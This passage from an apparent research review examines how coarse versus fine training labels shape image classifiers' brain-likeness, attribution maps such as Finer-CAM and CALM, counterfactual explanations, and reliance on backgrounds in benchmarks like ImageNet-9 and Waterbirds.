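The classes derived from CLIP raise the opposite concern, that they may work only because of what CLIP learned from its captions. An eight-class label carries at most three bits of information, but CLIP determined what those bits represent. To check this, the researchers made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A language model assigned each ImageNet class to one of the eight, and the researchers corrected its answers. The resulting network matched the 1,000-class network on human brain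 activity and beat it on human judgments, but did slightly worse on both than the network trained on the eight CLIP classes.

This result does not depend on CLIP, but it still depends on prior knowledge of human vision. The researchers chose the three distinctions because earlier studies had found that they organise the higher visual areas. Labels from WordNet are closer to an ordinary change of granularity, but they needed more classes to produce an advantage. Networks trained on them matched human judgments better than the 1,000-class network did from 10 classes upwards, and matched brain activity better only at 57. An advantage at eight classes therefore depends on where the boundaries between classes fall, as Chen and colleagues also found for accuracy.

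The pattern held in three larger networks, two of them convolutional (ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt) and the third a vision transformer. When trained on coarse CLIP classes, each matched or exceeded its 1,000-class version in comparisons with brain activity and human judgments. Mehta and Bonner trained only one network per condition here, and they tested the transformer after 20 of its 90 planned training passes.

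### Broad categories first, then specific ones

A network can learn both coarse and fine labels. In *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021) trained small convolutional networks on photographs from 30 everyday categories, such as lion and banana, which belong to 10 broader ones, such as mammal and fruit. Some networks learned only the coarse or only the fine labels, and others learned one set and then the other.

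The accuracies in the table come from a linear classifier trained on each network's features and tested on photographs from a different collection. The last column is the average correlation between the similarities in the network and those in the brain activity of three people.

| Training labels | Accuracy on 10 broad categories | Accuracy on 30 everyday categories | Correlation with brain activity |
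|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday only | 90% | 87% | 0.496 |
| Broad only | 93% | 80% | 0.422 |
| Everyday, then broad | 94% | 85% | 0.503 |
| Broad, then everyday | 93% | 86% | 0.538 |

The network trained only on broad labels lost some detail but kept much of it. Although it was never trained to tell a lemon from a banana, its features still supported 80% accuracy on the 30 everyday categories. It also did slightly better on the broad categories than the network trained on everyday labels, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues usually found, but the three-point gap amounts to only about 14 of the 467 test images.

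Ahn and colleagues also altered the test photographs by shifting, rotating, rescaling or blurring them, changing their brightness, or adding random black and white dots. They increased each change in steps and assigned every altered image to the category whose training images had average network features most similar to its own. The network that learned broad labels first and everyday labels second was generally the most robust, especially to dots and blur.

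In their statistical model, each added step of dots cut the odds of correctly naming an everyday category by 56% in the network trained only on everyday labels, and by 47% in the one that learned broad labels first. Each step of blur cut the odds by 71% and 65%. Training on broad labels alone did not bring the same benefit. On the broad categories, each step of dots cut the odds by 67% in the network trained only on broad labels, compared with 52% in the one trained only on everyday labels.

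The networks with two sets of labels also had a second round of training, which could improve robustness by itself. The extra round doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the network that learned the same labels in the opposite order also had one and was less robust to the dots.

Another test used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When the answers were everyday categories, the network that learned broad labels first matched the shape in 59% of the answers that matched either shape or texture, and the network that learned them second did so in 55%. Both networks trained on a single set of labels matched the texture more often than the shape. When the answers were broad categories, none of the four networks matched the shape more often than the texture.

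In Ahn and colleagues' brain results, the coarsest labels gave the lowest correlation. This appears to contradict Mehta and Bonner, but the two studies compare different ranges of class counts. Ahn and colleagues' "fine" labels had 30 classes, which is within Mehta and Bonner's coarse range of 2 to 64. Ahn and colleagues also had brain responses to only 60 photographs, and only the networks with the highest and lowest correlations differed significantly.

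### Detail and organisation are different measures

Fine labels can preserve more detail while coarse labels can produce more human-like similarities. Suppose a network represents each photograph with two numbers, one positive for animals and negative for vehicles, and the other positive for white things and negative for black ones. A network that has to separate all four combinations needs both numbers, but one that only has to separate animals from vehicles barely develops the colour number.

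| | Network with fine labels | Network with coarse labels |
|---|---|---|
| White poodle | (2, 3) | (3, 0.3) |
| Black labrador | (2, −3) | (3, −0.3) |
| White van | (−2, 3) | (−3, 0.3) |
| Black truck | (−2, −3) | (−3, −0.3) |
| Distance from poodle to labrador | 6 | 0.6 |
| Distance from poodle to van | 4 | 6 |

Most people would say the poodle is more like the labrador than like the van. Only the coarse network's distances fit that judgment. But if each number varies between photographs of the same thing with a standard deviation of 0.5, the fine network's colour number separates the poodle from the labrador almost every time, while the coarse network's does so only 73% of the time. Both networks separate animals from vehicles almost perfectly.

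Accuracy measures whether the information is present, while similarity analysis depends on how strongly each feature is expressed relative to the others. Multiplying the fine network's animal number by ten would make its similarities match people's without adding any information.

One of Mehta and Bonner's checks supports this account. They predicted brain activity using a linear model that gave each network feature a new weight, rather than comparing similarities directly. Networks trained on eight coarse classes then came close to the 1,000-class network, and those trained on 32 matched it. Reweighting largely removed the advantage of coarse labels. Both kinds of network contained the features, but coarse training had given the broad ones more weight.

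Reweighting explains only part of the difference. Mehta and Bonner also reduced each network's representation to its strongest few directions of variation, to test whether the broad structure was already dominant in the 1,000-class network. With three or more directions kept, the coarse-trained network still fitted data from brains and people better, so discarding the weaker directions did not turn one representation into the other.

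A network trained on fine labels learns some broad structure even when nothing in training indicates which classes are related. *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition* (Huang, Zhen and Liu, 2021) examined AlexNet trained on the 1,000 ImageNet labels. The network's responses to toy poodles and miniature poodles had a correlation of 0.99, and its responses to snails and fur coats had a correlation of −0.62. Across all pairs of classes, similarity in the network had a correlation of 0.56 with closeness in WordNet. When Huang and colleagues retrained the network on 19 classes or on 2, the groupings became coarser.

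Hong and colleagues' pretraining results also showed that networks can lose a lot of detail when the labels are very coarse. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that people recognise far more categories than a few broad distinctions could support. They suggest that broad labels might come first and finer ones later, the order that worked best for Ahn and colleagues. However, Chang and colleagues found that keeping the coarse labels during fine training can reduce accuracy on the fine classes.

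None of these measures identifies the regions a network used, and some of the coarse labels make scenery useful evidence. One of the three distinctions behind the handcrafted classes is "indoor or outdoor", which walls or sky would often be enough to determine. Ahn and colleagues' shape test comes closest to measuring evidence, since it changes the image and records the network's answer, but it separates shape from texture across the whole picture rather than the object from its background.

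## Changing the comparison class for a trained classifier

Researchers can keep one trained network and change the comparison class instead of relabelling the training images. The parts of a photograph that support "herring gull" may differ from those that support "herring gull" rather than "black-backed gull", even though the network processes the photograph the same way in both cases.

### Explaining one class against another

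A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened rather than another. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on how people explain things to each other, Miller (2018) reports a condition that the philosopher Peter Lipton set for such explanations. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one has to name a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. For a classifier, P is the predicted class and Q is the comparison class.

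Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies by their body parts. Beetles and flies have six legs and spiders have eight. Having six legs explains why the program labels a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", but not why it labels a picture "fly" rather than "beetle". Explaining the second choice requires a feature that differs between flies and beetles, such as the number of eyes, which is five for flies and two for beetles in Miller's simplified table.

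The question "Why this class?" doesn't specify an alternative. Lipton argued that reading it as "Why this class rather than not this class?" amounts to asking for every cause. An ordinary attribution map is also made without specifying an alternative, so it can highlight features that sibling classes share. Lipton thought a comparison works best when the two cases have largely similar histories, because the differences then stand out. Sibling classes meet this condition better than an owl and a truck, which differ in almost every way.

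### One photograph and three classes

In the following invented example, each class's logit is the sum of contributions from three regions of a photograph of a bird of species A. The other two classes are species B, which is a sibling class, and a fish.

| Region | Species A | Species B | Fish | A minus B | A minus fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 3.0 | 2.9 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| Head | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
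| Background | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

The ordinary map for species A ranks the wing first. But the wing adds almost as much to species B's score, so it supplies only 0.1 of A's 1.6 lead over B, and the head supplies the other 1.5.

If masking a region removes its contributions and changes nothing else, masking the wing lowers the probability of A in a choice between the two species only from 83% to 82%, while masking the head instead lowers it to 52%.

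When the comparison class is the fish, the wing is again the strongest evidence for the bird, and the background counts against the bird, as open water might. In this one photograph and one network, the broad comparison depends mostly on the wing and the fine comparison mostly on the head.

### How Finer-CAM works

Finer-CAM, the method from Zhang and colleagues, produces such difference maps for real networks. Where Grad-CAM uses the gradient of one logit, Finer-CAM uses the gradient of

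y(c) − γ × y(d)

where y(c) is the logit of the target class, y(d) is the logit of a similar class, and γ sets the strength of the comparison. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the weight of feature map k becomes

αₖ(c) − γ × αₖ(d)

where αₖ(c) and αₖ(d) are the weights Grad-CAM would give that feature map for each class. The rest of the procedure is the same as in Grad-CAM. Finer-CAM doesn't need a photograph of the similar class, because the network's own weights for that class provide the comparison.

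When γ is 0, the result is the ordinary Grad-CAM map, and when γ is 1, it is the full difference. Zhang and colleagues use 0.6 by default. In the invented example, this gives the head 1.70 and the wing 1.26, so the head scores higher but the wing remains visible. The head scores higher than the wing whenever γ is above about 0.42.

Subtracting one finished Grad-CAM map from another would not give the same result, because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. If a patch lowers A's logit by 2 and B's by 3, it adds 1 to A's lead over B, but both finished maps show zero there. In the paper's examples, subtracting finished maps also left more noise in the background.

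By default, Finer-CAM compares the target class with three similar classes and averages the results before setting negative values to zero. Zhang and colleagues measure how similar two classes are to the network by the cosine similarity of their final-layer weights. When they test one comparison class at a time, they use the classes the network ranks second, third and fourth for the photograph.

The highlighted region depends a good deal on the comparison class. For one bird with a yellow neck and chest, Grad-CAM highlights the yellow areas, but the three most similar classes also have yellow bodies. Comparing the bird with each of these classes in turn highlights the wing, the head and the back.

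### Tests of Finer-CAM

Zhang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CLIP's frozen image features, using five fine-grained datasets: two of birds, one of 196 car models, one of 70 aircraft families and one of 414 fish species. The table shows Grad-CAM's score first and Finer-CAM's second.

| Dataset | Deletion (lower is better) | Relative drop (higher is better) | Activation inside the true box |
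|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 0.079, 0.076 | 0.174, 0.192 | not measured |
| CUB birds | 0.024, 0.024 | 0.101, 0.112 | 0.582, 0.629 |
| Cars | 0.024, 0.024 | 0.055, 0.060 | 0.561, 0.565 |
| Aircraft | 0.039, 0.039 | 0.097, 0.113 | 0.608, 0.614 |
| Fish | 0.037, 0.039 | 0.177, 0.193 | not measured |

The deletion score tracks the target class's probability as the highest-scoring pixels are removed, and Finer-CAM hardly changes it. Even the small gain on Birds-525 is doubtful, because the paper elsewhere reports 0.080 for what appears to be the same design. Zhang and colleagues argue that this test is poorly suited to fine distinctions, because it leaves out the similar classes and keeps removing pixels long after the important details are gone.

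The Finer-CAM paper's preferred measure is the relative drop, which subtracts the most similar class's fall in probability from the target class's. With the top 5% of pixels masked, Finer-CAM improved the relative drop in 29 of 30 comparisons, which covered three CAM variants, the five datasets, and features from both CLIP and DINOv2, a self-supervised network.

The improvement is consistent but not surprising, because the method selects pixels by almost exactly the criterion used to score them. On Birds-525, the relative drop was 0.174 for plain Grad-CAM, which makes no comparison between classes. Comparing the target with the second-ranked class raised it to 0.198, comparing it with the third-ranked class raised it to 0.178, and comparing it with the fourth left it at 0.174. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using the second-ranked class optimises the measure directly. The test therefore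 supports the narrow claim that Finer-CAM finds pixels that help separate a particular pair of classes.

The other settings mattered less. The relative drop peaked at γ = 0.8 and declined slightly at higher values. Averaging the three comparisons before setting negative values to zero gave 0.192, averaging them afterwards gave 0.191, and taking the maximum gave 0.184.

Finer-CAM also put more of its activation inside the true box, especially on CUB. That share can rise without the maps covering more of the bird, because a small bright spot on the head is entirely inside the box and background that supports both classes cancels out.

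Some of the classifiers were weak. The CLIP-based one reached 58.4% accuracy on CUB and 53.9% on the aircraft images. In the failures Zhang and colleagues show, Grad-CAM highlights large areas away from the object, often because the classifier misclassified the image, and Finer-CAM does no better. Finer-CAM also adds little when the classes with the closest logits don't look like the target class.

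### Checking difference maps against known differences

CUB includes annotations of each species' features, so researchers can compare a difference map with the parts that distinguish two species. In *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) did this for 191 pairs of classes that differ in at most three of seven body parts. The fish crow and Brandt's cormorant, for example, differ in the head and wing. For each photograph, the researchers marked the pixels of the differing parts and measured how well the difference between the two classes' maps ranked those pixels above the rest. A perfect score was 100.

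CAM scored 29.6 on average, and the four gradient methods tested scored between 13.9 and 21.4. The better version of CALM, the researchers' own method, scored 34.3. CAM's score rose from 24.1 for pairs that differ in one part to 32.2 for pairs that differ in three, but larger marked areas are also easier to hit by chance.

These low scores don't necessarily mean that the maps are wrong. The annotations record how the species differ, but a network may separate them by something else, such as the background, and a map that correctly showed this would score badly.

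### Maps summed over a coarse class

Kim and colleagues also moved in the other direction, from a fine class to a coarse one. CALM replaces the last layers of a convolutional network with two branches. One estimates where in the image the deciding cue is, and the other estimates the class given a cue at each location. The map for class y at location z is their product:

s(y, z) = p(y | z, image) × p(z | image)

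CALM's map for class y gives, at each location z, the probability that the cue is at z and the class is y. Adding up the map over all locations gives the probability of that class, and adding up the maps of several classes gives a map for the whole group. CALM has to train new layers, so it can't explain an existing classifier without changing it. Its better version scored 70.4% on ImageNet, against 74.5% for an ordinary network, but slightly beat the ordinary network on CUB.

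For a photograph of an Afghan hound, the map for that breed marked only part of the dog. The sum over all 116 dog classes covered the whole dog, and the sum over all 1,000 ImageNet classes extended beyond it. The box scores on CUB, where Kim and colleagues summed over all 200 bird classes, show the same pattern.

| Map | CUB, one class | CUB, summed | ImageNet, one class | ImageNet, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
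| CALM, version with better difference maps | 52.5 | 65.4 | 62.5 | 62.8 |
| CALM, other version | 61.3 | 68.0 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| CAM | 61.1 | 63.4 | 62.4 | 60.6 |

The scores are averages over three network designs. CAM's gain on CUB came mostly from one of them, ResNet-50, whose score rose from 63.0 to 67.4, while VGG's stayed about the same. On ImageNet, the researchers chose the groups by hand so that every class in a group had the same body structure, and 330 of the 1,000 classes had no partner. The groups therefore favour maps that cover whole objects, and results for an arbitrary level of a label hierarchy could differ.

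The formula also limits how much summing can change the map. Each sibling's map adds up to that sibling's probability, so if the network gives the Afghan hound 99%, all the other breeds together can add at most 1%. Summing changes the map most when several siblings share the probability, as they often do in fine-grained tasks.

### Why this can agree with the iNatLoc500 result

These maps seem to contradict the retraining experiment. Kim and colleagues found that maps for single fine classes highlight small parts, while with species labels, Cole and colleagues got boxes larger than the animal.

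Both can be true, as the earlier example of the owl's face showed. A map can peak sharply on a small part and still produce a large box if the cut-off has to be low.

The two experiments also differ in whether the features can change. Summing keeps the features and combines the places where they support any of the sibling classes, while retraining with order labels can change them, for instance by making an outline common to all owls more important.

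The choice of map may matter too. Cole and colleagues' scores fell when they averaged a species network's CAMs, whose weights can cancel. CALM's scores are probabilities, which cannot cancel when summed. Kim and colleagues' CAM results improved on CUB but worsened on ImageNet. Testing CALM on iNatLoc500, with both summing and retraining, would show whether the choice of map explains the disagreement.

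### Changing the image until the answer changes

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to an image that would change the classifier's answer from one class to another. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) start with a photograph that a network assigns to one class and another that it assigns to the comparison class. They then look for a region in the first photograph, and a region in the second to replace it with, so that the swap pushes the network towards the comparison class. People learning to tell bird species apart did better when they saw these explanations along with the training examples.

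Searching through possible replacements takes time. SCOUT (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020) instead finds the regions from attribution maps, according to *Making Heads or Tails* (2022).

Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, adapted the idea to photographs that a network misclassifies, comparing the wrong answer with the right one. Their method, FG-VCE, takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weakens the features around each position in turn, and scores that position by how much the prediction changes.

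The method then replaces the highest-scoring feature with one from a set of 20 correctly classified photographs. The replacement must resemble the original feature and raise the probability of the correct class. The method repeats this until the classifier's answer is correct or it has made 100 replacements. One map shows the features it removed, which supported the wrong class, and another shows the features it added, which support the correct one.

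In one example, the network mistook a cactus wren for a roadrunner (genus *Geococcyx*). The first map highlights the head, which supported "Geococcyx", and the second highlights the area around the feet, which supported "cactus wren" after the replacement. An ordinary attribution map can look almost the same whether the network is right or wrong, so the pair of maps is more useful for finding the source of an error.

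Zhang, Yin and Lee compared FG-VCE with 12 other methods on CUB and a dataset of dog breeds. They measured deletion and insertion. Insertion restores the highest-scoring pixels to a blurred image, and a faster rise in the class's probability gives a better score. With a ResNet-50 on CUB, FG-VCE had the best insertion score, 43.02 against 41.31 for the next method. It also had the best deletion score, although the paper gives that score as 10.27 in one table and 9.27 in another. But SCOUT had a better deletion score on the dog dataset (11.24 against 12.08), and another method had a higher insertion score on CUB with a different network.

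Replacing features is an intervention, so it shows that the change was enough to correct the answer. But the method changes the network's internal features, possibly to a combination that no real photograph would produce. A different set of replacement photographs could also lead to a different correction.

Generative models avoid the first problem by editing the picture itself. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) describes a method that confines the edits to one chosen region, for example to turn a jay into a bulbul, another kind of bird. According to the paper, unrestricted edits can lead to misleading conclusions. If an edit changes the head, the wing and the branch at once, we can't tell which change mattered.

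### When the map changes but the network does not

Every column in the invented example comes from the same run of the network on one photograph, so the move from wing to head results from changing the comparison class, not the network's computation. Trędowicz and colleagues found a similar effect without comparing classes. When they chose pixels to preserve a frozen network's description of every image patch instead of the class probability, the selected pixels spread across the object.

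Difference maps therefore can't show that training on a finer task makes a network use smaller details. A network trained only to tell birds from fish might never have learned the head feature.

A difference map can also leave out evidence that the classifier uses. In the invented example, the background supplies 9% of species A's logit but none of its lead over species B. It still raises both logits and affects the choice between bird and fish. The same may happen in a CUB photograph from Zhang and colleagues, where Grad-CAM highlights a beach and Finer-CAM suppresses it. They suggest that the beach disappears when the comparison classes share that background. For the two warblers that live in different trees, the map would still show the trees, because they favour one species over the other.

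A study that used ordinary maps for a coarse task and difference maps for a fine one could thus report less reliance on the background when only the type of map had changed. To avoid this, researchers can ask both networks the same question. A species network's preference for "bird" over "fish" is

ln(total probability of the bird species / total probability of the fish species)

The gradient of this quantity weights each bird species by its share of the total bird probability, and each fish species by its share of the total fish probability. In the example, the wing scores 4.0 on the resulting map, the head 1.2 and the background −1.0. Researchers can compare this map with one from a network trained only on "bird" and "fish". If the two maps differ more than maps from networks retrained on the same labels differ from each other, the training labels are the likely reason.

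## Removing or replacing the background

Attribution maps suggested that the coarsest labels on iNatLoc500 lead a network to rely more on the background, but maps are not causal evidence. Researchers can test background use directly by removing or replacing the background and measuring how much accuracy the classifier loses.

The effect of removing or replacing the background may depend on why the task is hard. Two gull species are hard to tell apart because they look alike. A keyboard's space bar is hard to recognise because it is a plain strip of plastic, and a hockey puck is hard to recognise because it fills so little of the photograph. Only the gull example is hard because the labels are fine-grained. Most background experiments vary how visible the object is or which classes are in the test, and very few vary how fine-grained the labels are.

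### Nine coarse classes with swapped backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built the ImageNet-9 benchmark by grouping 370 ImageNet classes into nine: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. One altered version covers the box around the object with repeated copies of a strip of the surrounding scene and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Others place the object on a background from a different photograph, either of the same class or of a random class.

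Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached about 40–50% accuracy on background-only images, compared with 11% for guessing, and did about as well on the original photographs. Some of this accuracy may come from traces of the removed object's size, since a network trained only on objects against black still reached about 23% on the background-only images.

Xiao and colleagues measure how much an ordinary classifier uses the background by subtracting its accuracy on random backgrounds from its accuracy on backgrounds of the right class. Both sets of images contain cut-out objects with rough edges, so the effect of cutting and pasting on accuracy largely cancels out. The table compares two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on the nine classes and the other on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

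| Test images | Trained on 9 classes | Trained on 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Object on a background of the same class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a random background | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Gap between the two | 14.3 points | 6.0 points |
| Background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |

The 1,000-class network has less than half the gap, but it is hardly better at recognising objects in the wrong scene. Its gap is smaller almost entirely because matching backgrounds help it less than they help the nine-class network. This may be partly because ImageNet has 630 classes outside the nine groups, and some of them, such as "seashore", describe scenery. If these answers count as errors, a network that labels a bird on a beach "seashore" loses accuracy even though the background matches.

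Across all the designs tested, the gap was 13 to 22 points for networks trained on nine classes and 6 to 14 points for those trained on ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class.

### Finer labels on the same photographs

The 1,000-class network had both finer labels and more training images, so Xiao and colleagues tested each explanation separately. They chose 16 ImageNet classes from each of the nine groups and merged them in steps, dividing the same photographs into 144, 72, 36, 18 or 9 classes.

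The background gap was 13.3 points with the finest labels, 2.3 points (about 15%) smaller than with the coarsest. Finer labels also lowered accuracy on the original photographs. In a separate test, the gap was almost the same with the largest training set as with the smallest, though the largest had 16 times as many images.

Xiao and colleagues report that finer labels bring a slight improvement and more data an even smaller one. Neither explains why ImageNet training reduces the gap so much, and they leave that question open. In the main text, they say more strongly that the tests give no evidence for either explanation.

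Of these background experiments, this one comes closest to varying granularity alone. Going from 9 to 144 labels also leaves each class with a sixteenth as many images, but the data test makes that an unlikely cause of the smaller gap. The larger number of classes could still be the cause. Splitting each of the nine groups into 16 random subsets would test this, because it would add classes without making them more specific.

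### What a background reveals about the class

Fine labels should reduce background use if the background indicates roughly what kind of object is present but not exactly which one. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, provide some evidence for this. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and filled the holes with generated scenery, checking each result by eye. Six representative networks still predicted the missing object's exact class, out of 1,000, for 13.3% of the images on average.

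About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one. The background alone therefore led to the right class or one of these similar classes in roughly 35% of cases. Traces of the object left behind by the filling could explain some of this, but the result fits the idea that backgrounds are more useful for identifying broad groups than single classes.

The opposite control kept the objects and replaced the backgrounds with plain black, plain white or random noise. Accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs, so networks with 1,000 fine classes rely mainly on the object but also use the background.

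In the main experiment, Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds that had belonged to increasingly different classes. Their distance between classes i and j is

D(i, j) = 1 − cosine similarity of the final-layer weights for i and j

Finer-CAM uses the same similarity to choose its comparison classes. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten networks on a common scale, averaged them, and ranked all the classes by distance from each background's original class. They then tested 35 networks on 953,862 composite images.

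Accuracy fell steadily with distance in every network, by 9 to 19 points between the nearest and farthest classes. The average drop was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after adjusting for the object's position and size and the average difficulty of each background and cut-out object. A background from a sibling class therefore usually lowers accuracy less than one from an unrelated class.

The steady decline depends on measuring distance by how classifiers separate the classes; distances in WordNet gave a different curve. The trend also reversed for many individual backgrounds with roads, rooms or other human-made surroundings, where accuracy rose as the object became less related to the scene.

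A network can detect an object despite a misleading background. Bersch and colleagues examined one vision transformer's internal activity patch by patch. In some of its errors, many patches still indicated the right class, which was among the network's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. The researchers did not establish what causes such errors.

### Birds on land and water

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to make the background a strong shortcut. They cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto scenes of oceans, lakes or forests. The labels are coarse. Gulls, ducks and similar species are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training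 images show a waterbird on land.

A ResNet-50 reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images weighted to match the training proportions. It reached only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, even though it classified every training image correctly. Its accuracy on that combination had been 6.7% after one pass through the training images. A rule that used only the background would score zero there, so the network seems to have learned little beyond that rule by that point. It presumably fitted the exceptions to the rule later, partly by memorising them.

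Training that minimises the loss of the worst group raised accuracy on that group from 6.7% to 86.0%, again after one pass through the training data. The birds themselves therefore contain enough information to classify most of the images. Ordinary training makes poor use of this information because the background is easy to learn and predicts the label 95% of the time.

The coarse labels also hide differences between species. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports a test that changed the mix of species within the rare combinations. Worst-group accuracy fell for most training methods, including a drop of about 34.7% for PDE. A score for "waterbirds on land" therefore depends partly on which waterbird species are in the test set.

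Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95% correlation and trained only on the two coarse labels. Their Waterbirds results show that networks use a background this predictive, but they don't show whether training on species labels would change how much the networks use it.

### Masking backgrounds behind 200 species

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, expect fine-grained classifiers to be especially prone to background bias because the classes differ only subtly, each class has few photographs, and backgrounds often reflect a species' habitat. Xiao and colleagues had considered the opposite possibility, that a network has to look at the object to make fine distinctions because related classes share backgrounds.

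Aniraj and colleagues trained networks to identify the 200 CUB species in ordinary photographs, then tested how well they identified the species in the Waterbirds images. They used three sizes each of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and ViT, a vision transformer. In this experiment, they trained only the final classifier. In the masked images, everything that a segmentation network identified as background is black.

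| Network | CUB photographs | CUB, masked | Waterbirds images | Waterbirds, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, small | 86.56% | 78.60% | 55.82% | 67.12% |
| ConvNeXt, base | 88.00% | 77.52% | 65.96% | 68.51% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 88.05% | 78.68% | 66.83% | 70.69% |
| ViT, small | 88.26% | 82.27% | 71.15% | 77.59% |
| ViT, base | 89.20% | 87.69% | 76.65% | 83.00% |
| ViT, large | 89.79% | 88.91% | 80.76% | 85.61% |

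New backgrounds lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 points, but the background accounts for only part of this drop. With the backgrounds blacked out, the two sets of images should show much the same birds, yet every network did 3 to 11 points worse on the Waterbirds version. Cutting and pasting may have damaged the bird images, or the segmentation network may have outlined the birds less accurately.

Removing a background can also give very different results from replacing it, since a new scene can be evidence for the wrong species. Masking the original background lowered the base ViT's score by only 1.5 points, while substituting a new one lowered it by 12.6. Masking alone would have led to the conclusion that this network hardly uses the background.

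The background affected the networks' answers, but they didn't need it to tell the species apart. When Aniraj and colleagues trained all the layers of the base ViT, it reached 91.37% accuracy with masked images in training and testing, compared with 89.38% with ordinary photographs. The base ConvNeXt reached 90.31% with masked images and 89.62% with ordinary photographs.

Training all the layers on ordinary photographs lowered the ViT's accuracy on the Waterbirds images from 76.65% to 68.36% but raised the ConvNeXt's from 65.96% to 76.20%. The ViT's accuracy on CUB hardly changed. More training on fine labels therefore doesn't have a consistent effect on background use. The longer training also used different image alterations, which may have contributed to these changes.

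Aniraj and colleagues also removed the background inside the network, by blanking the background positions in the last feature maps. With all layers trained, the ConvNeXt scored 78.42% on the Waterbirds images with this method, compared with 87.01% when they masked the background in the image itself. Information about the background had probably spread to positions over the bird by the last layer. A background attribution ratio calculated from that layer would count this information as part of the bird.

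These experiments show that species classifiers use backgrounds, but none includes a coarse classifier for comparison. Aniraj and colleagues' claim that fine-grained tasks are particularly vulnerable is therefore still a prediction. Researchers could test it by training one copy of each network on CUB's orders and another on its species, then scoring both copies on orders in the Waterbirds images.

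### Objects that are hard to recognise by themselves

*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) studied 15 ImageNet classes with unusually strong shortcuts. The classes include ski, snorkel, hockey puck, balance beam, space bar and howler monkey. An earlier project had examined the five features that contributed most to each class's logit in one network, and for these 15 classes all five were shortcuts.

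Moayeri and colleagues had people outline the objects, then removed the objects in different ways and retested the networks. The results below are for networks pretrained on ImageNet, with a new final layer trained on the 15 classes. DeiT is a vision transformer.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | DeiT |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 94.25% | 96.79% |
| Object greyed out | 75.94% | 84.22% |
| Box around the object greyed out | 69.39% | 80.48% |
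| Box filled with neighbouring scenery | 67.38% | 81.15% |

Random guessing would be correct 6.7% of the time. After rescaling for chance, ResNet-50 keeps 69% of its performance when scenery replaces the object, and DeiT keeps 83%. Greying out only the object leaves its outline visible, which may be why accuracy is highest in that test. Without the new final layer, DeiT had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and it still predicted the missing object's class more than half the time, several times as often as for a more typical set of classes.

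In another test, Moayeri and colleagues added equal amounts of noise to the object and to the background. For the 15 classes, background noise often reduced accuracy more than object noise. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (2022) reports that the relative effect of the two depends strongly on the class of object.

Hard ImageNet is hard because its objects provide weak evidence, not because its classes are similar. None of the other 14 classes is an animal, so dense foliage is almost enough to identify a howler monkey. Foliage would be much less useful for distinguishing several monkey species from the same forest. Moayeri and colleagues also chose the classes because they offer shortcuts, so these results don't show how common such heavy background use is.

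Object size is part of the explanation. The objects in Hard ImageNet are smaller and farther from the centre than those in the comparison set, and the standard cropping of test images sometimes removes them altogether. Howler monkeys and baseball players are larger and more central. For these classes, Moayeri and colleagues suggest instead that the foliage and the playing field are very easy to recognise.

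### Small and off-centre objects

In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) varied the size and position of objects while keeping the labels the same. They cut out the box around each ImageNet object, resized it, and pasted it into the centre or the top right corner of a background. The background was either the object's own, with the original object removed, or a random one. The table shows a ConvNeXt network's accuracy on centred objects.

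| Share of the image | Own background | Random background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 79.82% | 67.43% | 12.4 points |
| 14% | 74.42% | 50.81% | 23.6 points |
| 6% | 59.62% | 20.15% | 39.5 points |

The background made about three times as much difference for the smallest objects as for the largest. Position mattered less. Moving the smallest objects to the corner lowered accuracy to 50.14% on their own backgrounds and 14.98% on random ones. The other four networks Fatima and colleagues tested also did much worse with small objects on random backgrounds.

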